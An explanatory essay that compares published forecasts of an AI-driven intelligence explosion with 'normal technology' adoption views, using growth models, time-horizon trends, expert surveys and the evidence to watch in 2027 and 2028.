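AI 2027 is mostly about AI research, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) forecasts an acceleration in technology generally. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI will probably drive a century of progress in less than ten years. To illustrate the speed, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. In that timeline, people land on the Moon in mid-1929, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

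The argument holds even if AI improves no faster than exponentially. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and by one estimate AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as humans'. If the human rate is 5%, AI labour increases about 26-fold every year. If AI labour starts at a thousandth of human labour, the combined total grows by 7.5% in the first year, by 65% in the second and about tenfold in the third. The total follows a hockey stick even though each part grows at a steady rate, as the total food supply did when farmed food overtook foraged food.

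As a rough estimate from Jones's growth model, American research effort would have to grow by about 50% a year, instead of 4.2%, for technology to grow ten times as fast in the long run. AI labour could therefore grow far more slowly than MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate and still supply enough research effort for a century of technological progress in a decade.

Their forecast is more vulnerable to work that thinking can't speed up. They expect mathematics and computer science to accelerate more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. If the slow fields hold back the fast ones, the world could make much less than a century's worth of progress in a decade. They also argue that people and institutions would struggle to keep up. They compare this to a world where invention continues at its ordinary pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty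 minutes a day.

### A joint paper from September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses an incremental model to estimate when research will be automated and a hockey-stick model for what might happen afterwards. The paper has more than twenty authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

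*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* extends the time-horizon trend since 2024, with a doubling about every three months, and suggests that AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. This forecast is cautious because it leaves about a year for the trend to slow down. With a doubling time of 89 days, a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 would reach 500 hours, about three months of work, by June 2027.

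The second part begins once AI does all the research. The paper estimates that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, where tokens are the small pieces of text that language models produce. If an AI needs 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, that output would match the work of 20 million researchers. The paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction, and it assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems.

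One paper averages estimates for three areas of AI research and calculates that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, compared with 40 months if the doubling time stayed constant. By the end of those 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

The formula also implies that all later doublings together would take less than two more months, which can't be right. The paper acknowledges that the mathematics fails in this limit, because some problems have to be solved in order and hardware speed is limited. Its central estimates of r are also uncertain, and in two of the three areas the plausible range includes values at which progress would slow down.

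### Forecasts in which adoption sets the pace

The September paper accepts that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Such delays are central to the forecast by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their main precedent is electricity, which factories took about forty years to gain much from because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

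Under this forecast, the economy changes incrementally, but AI may still progress rapidly on tests. A time horizon of 2,000 hours in 2028 wouldn't refute it, but evidence that hospitals, courts and banks had handed over their most important decisions to AI within a year or two would count heavily against it.

The electricity comparison is least convincing inside AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as it works. In March 2026, AI did about 1% of Anthropic's research largely by itself, with people overseeing it only in broad terms. By August the figure was 26%, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Sales have also grown much faster than the comparison would suggest. Anthropic's annualised revenue has increased about tenfold a year for several years, according to AI Futures Project.

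Fast growth from a small base is weak evidence about the economy as a whole. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, $10 billion would become $100 trillion in four years, roughly what the world produces in a year. AI Futures Project itself expects the growth to slow soon. Adoption can also be very fast in one sector while most firms see no effect on productivity, and nine in ten executives reported no effect.

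### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's median forecast is an 80% chance that most members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' two answers together imply only about a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050.

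AGI here means AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Automating one company's research is a much lower bar, so part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definition, and the rest from real disagreement. AI Futures Project also forecasts an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a standard at least as demanding as this definition of AGI. Halstead, one of its forecasters, thinks it quite unlikely that this AI would arrive more than five years after the automated coder once AI also speeds up hardware research.

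Steady growth in the time horizon doesn't support the median forecast of 2050 either. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would double about 41 times by then and reach trillions of hours. A panellist who agrees with the median forecast must expect the trend to level off or think it leaves out most of what a profession requires.

Either belief is defensible, but experts have a poor record of forecasting AI test results. The institute says recent results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Still, forecasters who underestimate test scores can be right that those scores mean little for ordinary jobs.

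*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers are also divided. Some of the disagreement may be over what "intelligence explosion" means. The study defines it as AI building better AI, "faster and better than the last time", with exponential growth as the result. But if every round is both faster and better than the last, growth is superexponential. A researcher who expects steady exponential growth could therefore say either that an intelligence explosion is coming or that it isn't.

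### How much of the dispute is about history

Fisher and Severini argue that the debate over AI's impact is more about the course of history than about machines. They divide it into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. The two camps disagree about whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, how long a period one can use for technological predictions, and whether innovations will grow faster than bottlenecks. Growth accelerates if they do, stays steady if the two keep pace, and stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster. Fisher and Severini think science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions.

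MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether electricity is a fair precedent for a technology that might do research itself. Both pairs could accept every number METR has published and still disagree about this.

Fisher and Severini's account describes the dispute over near-term dates much less well. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on the same scenario and use the same model, yet in April 2026 their median dates for an automated coder were two years apart. They changed their forecasts again within months because of new measurements, and nothing in their updates suggests they changed their minds about history. Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, before METR had published its first time horizons, when forecasters had much less to measure.

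Their doubts about expert surveys are still useful. In the surveys behind Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, about two-thirds of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. People who attend such events, or who choose to answer, may already believe that progress is accelerating. Readers can then mistake one group's interpretation of history for neutral expertise.

### What to look for in 2027 and 2028

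The forecasts for 2027 differ most clearly on whether AI research will still need people. Lifland and colleagues predict that a leading company will probably have AI systems good enough to replace its human researchers. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach about 500 hours by the end of the year. That could cover long, well-defined projects, but it doesn't imply that AI can decide which projects to pursue. The expert panel's median implies that AGI will almost certainly not exist in either year, though an AI that only automates AI research wouldn't contradict that forecast.

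In 2028, the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete will be better evidence for choosing between the forecasts than the length itself. If AI research has become self-improving in the way the hockey-stick forecasts require, that length should be doubling clearly faster than in 2026. The incremental forecast predicts no such change, even if AI can by then complete tasks that take a person a year. METR would need to test AI on much longer tasks to measure the difference.

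The September paper's mid-2028 date for months-long projects doesn't help show which model is right, because a steady trend is enough to reach it. The paper's tenfold speed-up isn't due by then either, since even if AI took over all AI research at the end of 2027, the 17 months would run until May 2029.

Data on the wider economy will probably take longer to show which forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that national productivity will stay on trend in 2028, even if AI companies have automated their own research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to accelerate once AI rivals human researchers, but they don't say that the acceleration must appear in growth statistics within a year. If AI companies automate research in 2027 and economic growth is ordinary in 2028, that outcome will be consistent with both forecasts.

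A deliberate slowdown would make it even harder to test which curve is right. Since August 2026, AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. If companies or governments slow development in 2027, a missed date would be weak evidence about either curve. Researchers would then have to find out whether the same effort and computing power were producing faster progress than before, and AI companies hold most of the data they would need.
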